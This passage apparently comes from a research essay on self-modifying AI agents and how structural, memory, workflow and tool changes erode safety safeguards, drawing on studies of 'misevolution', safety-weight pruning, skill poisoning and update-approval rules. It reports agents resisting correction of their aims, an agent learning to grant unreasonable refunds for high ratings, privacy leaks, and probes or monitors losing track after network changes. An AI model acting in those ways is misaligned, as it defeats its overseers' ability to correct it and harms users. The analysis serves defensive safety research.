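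Preserving aims can also be a problem. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended the agent to learn its aims gradually, it may change itself so that it stops learning them.

### Why growth rules offer no such protection

A rule that splits or prunes units meets neither of the two conditions, because it does not predict the agent's future behaviour or judge that behaviour by the agent's aims. Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary learning as self-modification, because in their framework a standard learning algorithm follows one fixed policy that includes the rule for learning from experience. A designer's fixed growth rule could also be part of such a policy, and the theorem would then not cover the aims of the network that the rule produces.

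A growth rule that optimises performance preserves only structure that affects measured performance. Suppose a unit becomes active only when a request is dangerous, and its activity makes the model refuse. If the training data contain no dangerous requests for a while, losing the unit would not affect performance on the current data. Jin and Li's rule would eventually remove it, and continual backpropagation could replace it even sooner.

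Growing a network without changing its outputs, as in Net2Net, initially preserves its refusals too. But later training can change them, and the new units add more ways for that to happen.

### Safeguards after a change of structure

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They tested changes to an agent's workflow, model, memory and tools. Workflow is the closest of these to structure because it determines which steps an agent takes and how it combines their results.

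For the workflow test, Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows written as code. The search started from a single call to a 72-billion-parameter language model and ran for 20 rounds, selecting workflows for their performance on programming problems. The model's weights never changed. They then asked the original and the optimised agent to write harmful code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and the share of successful attacks rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent.

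In the new workflow, which looked harmless, the model wrote three answers independently and a final step chose among them. That step could favour a more detailed answer, which made the output more harmful when the request was malicious. In one case, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages. Telling the final step to consider safety lowered the attack success rate only to 77.5 percent.

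This is direct evidence that a structural change selected for performance can weaken a safeguard without any change to the weights. However, it comes from one search with one model, and that model refused few harmful requests even before the search.

Research on pruning shows how a network could lose a safeguard without becoming less capable. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for parts of language models that matter for safety but not for ordinary tasks, and isolated about 3 percent of the parameters. Removing these made the models much less safe but left them about as useful. A similar search among low-rank components of the weight matrices isolated about 2.5 percent of the ranks.

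Wei and colleagues deliberately chose which safety-related weights to remove, so their experiment does not show that ordinary pruning would remove them. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) report in *Pruning for Protection* that moderate pruning made models more resistant to prompts designed to get around their safety training. The effect of pruning therefore depends on the method and the model. But a pruning rule that measured only ordinary performance would do little to protect the weights that Wei and colleagues identified.

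Wei and colleagues also found that fine-tuning that took little compute could still undo a model's safety training when they restricted changes to the safety-critical parts. The sleep framework and Cortex's Structural version may have a similar weakness. Both freeze old weights and train new ones, and the new weights might still change how the model responds to a dangerous request. Cortex's good results on unrelated questions do not rule this out, because a model can stop refusing harmful requests without scoring lower on such questions.

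### Safeguards after changes to weights, memory or tools

Most of the evidence on misevolution does not involve structural change. In one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, models trained themselves by inventing coding tasks and solving them. Every model became less safe on the safety tests used, even though the training tasks were not explicitly harmful. They also measured safety every ten steps over 200 training steps, and it declined gradually. Additional safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level.

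Saved memories greatly weakened one coding agent's safeguards even though its weights were fixed. The agent, which used a 480-billion-parameter model, spent three rounds solving programming problems and saving the strategies that worked. With these strategies in its context, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, the refusal rate rose to 66.9 percent.

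A tool can also be unsafe when an agent reuses it for a new task. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks, in which a tool from the first task could create a security problem in the second. For example, an agent might write a tool for unpacking archives and then use it on an archive designed to overwrite system files. Agents acted unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases, on average across eight models. This figure does not isolate the effect of reuse, because an agent that wrote new code for the second task could make the same mistake.

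Later studies have extended these tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes versions of the memory and tool experiments in a wider risk assessment. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examined cases in which stored experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of these cases, harmless records of how to carry out a task encouraged the agent to act when it should have refused. For instance, instructions for lighting something can be harmless in one household task and dangerous in another.

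*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could change their instructions, memory or tools with otherwise matching agents that could not, using three recent models and 48 series of tasks for a personal assistant. The changing agents usually completed more tasks, but they also caused failures such as disclosing private information that the task did not require. The unchanging agents remained safe on the same tests. Because the benchmark searches for tests on which the changing agent fails and the unchanging one does not, it can show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

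### How small losses add up

A series of changes can substantially weaken a safeguard even if each change does little damage. If each change preserves 99.5 percent of a safeguard's effectiveness, 50 changes preserve 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78 percent. An agent that refused 990 out of 1,000 harmful requests at the start would refuse about 985 after one change and 771 after 50.

A gate that allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than its predecessor would accept all 50 changes. The first loss would also be hard to detect. If testers used a different set of 1,000 requests for each version, the standard error of the difference would be about five requests, as large as the loss. Comparing each version with the original makes the total loss much easier to detect. A gate that required 95 percent of the original effectiveness would stop the series at the 11th change.

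Regulators of medical products face the same problem, which they call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated updates to a diagnostic program. They measured its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, alternating between the two. A rule that allowed losses of up to 5 points kept approving the updates because it compared each one only with the latest approved version. After 20 such updates, both measures would be 12.5 points lower.

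Comparing updates only with the original was also unreliable. This rule had the worst results in another simulation, in which the program improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The program had improved so much that later versions could be much worse than their predecessors and still pass. Feng and colleagues therefore designed rules that compare each update with every version approved so far, and these rules controlled the decline in the first simulation.

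If a safeguard works almost perfectly at the start, the original version is already a demanding standard for later ones. If later training improves the safeguard, the best approved version should become the standard.

### When a test no longer fits the agent

Comparing versions of an agent requires a test that measures the same thing each time. This is a particular concern for probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity to detect something, such as whether a request is dangerous.

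Suppose a probe gives a warning when a unit's activity exceeds 0.5, and the unit reaches 0.8 for dangerous requests about either chemistry or computer security. A growth rule then splits the unit in two. At first both halves respond as the original did, so the probe still works. After more training, however, one half might respond only to chemistry and the other only to computer security. If the probe were still attached to the chemistry half, it would miss every dangerous request about computer security, whether or not the model refused them.

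Researchers could detect the problem by retesting the probe on requests that people had labelled. If the test included equal numbers of dangerous requests on the two subjects, the probe's detection rate would fall from 100 to 50 percent. Using the old probe to label the new examples would carry over its mistakes.

Tests of behaviour can go out of date too. A test of how an agent answers questions will not reveal a vulnerability in a tool it has since written, unless the test makes the agent use that tool. Das and colleagues deal with this by designing tests around the changes the agent has made.

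They also found that the changing agents' written reasoning differed from that of the unchanging ones. Monitoring the reasoning reduced unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. It does not depend on particular units, so it might survive a change to the network better than a probe. But their agents' networks never changed. Monitoring also works only while an agent writes out reasoning that reveals what it is about to do.

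### What each check can catch

| Check | A failure it can catch or correct | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Saved versions | A harmful change that someone discovers later | Effects the agent has already had on the world |
| Records of where lessons came from | A lesson from a malicious or unreliable source | Harmless experience that the agent applies in the wrong place |
| Regression tests | Loss of a known skill or safeguard | Loss of anything without a test |
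| Statistical acceptance rules | A change that did well by luck | Damage to anything outside the score |
| Human approval | An unacceptable change that improves the score | Harm that is not visible in the proposed change |

A saved version of the agent has to include its structure as well as its weights, because weights trained after a unit splits, for example, would not fit the old network. The agent's memory, tools and records of unit activity also need saving, since any of them can affect what the agent does next.

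The later someone finds a problem, the more changes are lost by going back to an old version. If change 20 caused the harm and nobody noticed until change 50, restoring version 19 also discards 30 later changes, some of which may have been useful. Reversing only the harmful change may not work, because what the agent learned afterward may depend on it.

Provenance records, which show where a lesson came from, can narrow the search for a harmful one. Xu and colleagues warn that if untrusted text can enter an agent's memory automatically, a malicious instruction in one session can affect later ones. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this danger with skills, written procedures that an agent saves for later tasks. They alternated malicious and harmless tasks, then started a new session with only harmless ones. In all 21 combinations of agent and learning method,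 the agent saved unsafe skills, and in 15 these caused harm in the new session.

Their remedy records each skill's origin, revisions and results. It removes unsafe steps when the agent saves a skill and checks the record again when a task calls for that skill. This cut harm in the new session from 21.3 to 4.0 percent, but the agent also did worse on ordinary tasks in that session because the remedy sometimes removed useful steps along with unsafe ones. A second version that protected useful steps reduced harm by 16.0 points and lowered ordinary performance by at most 1.3 points.

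It is harder to trace where a lesson came from once it enters a network's weights. In the sleep framework, a log could link each new expert to the period of experience it learned from. Switching off an expert might then remove a harmful lesson, but it would also remove other lessons from the same period, and later experts may have learned to rely on the disabled expert.

Regression tests check that a new version can still do what earlier versions could. They should cover safeguards as well as skills, and report the worst results as well as the average. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that losses were concentrated in a few runs, so average performance could improve while an individual agent became much worse. The safety tests should stay hidden from the agent. Das and colleagues let agents see whether they had completed a task but never showed them their safety scores.

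### The price of statistical proof

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The designers set a limit δ on the probability that the agent will ever accept a change that does not improve its score. The *k*th test then gets an error allowance of

αₖ = δ/(*k*(*k* + 1)).

These allowances never add up to more than δ, however many tests there are. If δ is 0.05, the first test gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045.

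In one version of the test, the old and new agents answer the same randomly chosen questions, and only questions that exactly one of them gets right are counted. Suppose there are 20 such questions and the new agent answers 15 of them correctly. If the agents were equally good, the probability of a result at least this favourable would be 0.021. That is strong enough evidence for the first proposed change but not for the second.

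Wu and colleagues tried the rule in 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each, in which a program adjusted its settings for solving numerical problems. With only a quick preliminary test, the program accepted at least one change that did not improve the score in 76.5 percent of runs. With the full rule, it accepted no such changes, and average final performance rose from 75.8 to 77.7 percent. But the full rule used 8.9 times as many comparisons, and a simpler rule that gave every test an allowance of 0.05 did equally well with fewer comparisons.

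Strict tests also reject useful changes. In another simulation, the test had a 28.7 percent chance of detecting a modest improvement with an allowance of 0.05, but only a 4.6 percent chance with the smaller allowance for the tenth test. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, safeguards cut the rate of harmful changes from 12.4 to 6.2 percent but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5 percent. When the rules of a task have changed, rejecting an update can do harm by leaving an obsolete rule in place.

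The guarantee covers only the chosen score, so protecting a safeguard would take a second test. For example, designers could require that the refusal rate on harmful requests be no more than one percentage point below the original version's. If the versions showed no measured difference, the simplest formula in Wu and colleagues' paper would require about 74,000 paired comparisons for the first change and 154,000 for the tenth. More efficient tests would need fewer comparisons, but harmful requests that represent real use are expensive to collect.

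The rule also works only if the agent cannot change its error allowance and if the data remain comparable. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that standard methods for controlling errors over a series of tests assume a constant data distribution. Even if the distribution is constant, the test does not limit how bad a rare failure could be.

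### Human approval and time to inspect

The human review that Fan and colleagues recommend could stop a harmful change that passes every test. But reviewers would probably have accepted AFlow's optimised workflow, since it looked harmless, and they can learn little about what a network will do from a list of its new weights.

Review also takes time. At one hour each, reviewing the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds would take 80 hours. No one could review every split or removal in a system that checks its structure as often as Jin and Li's.

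Medical regulators have considered approving a procedure for making changes rather than each change. When Feng and colleagues wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration required a separate review for updates to programs it had already approved. It had proposed that companies specify in advance which changes they might make and how they would test them. Once the agency approved the plan, a company could make those changes without another review. A designer's fixed growth rule could be approved in the same way, but an agent that invents new kinds of change would soon go beyond what anyone had approved.

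Supporters of slow structural change can reply that it leaves time for inspection. This helps if testers use that time and harm develops gradually, as it did in Shao and colleagues' self-training models. Testing those models every ten steps would have given a warning long before training ended.

Memory can change behaviour more suddenly. In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, a customer-service agent's safety stayed stable for many rounds and then collapsed by round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. Making structural changes slowly would not have prevented this, because the agent's memory changed between them.

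If growth leaves a network's outputs unchanged, a test run immediately afterwards will show no problems, so testers should check again once the weights have had time to adapt, before the next structural change. They also need to keep the original version working for comparison. In the earlier example of 50 structural changes, that would mean maintaining it for more than four years at one change a month.
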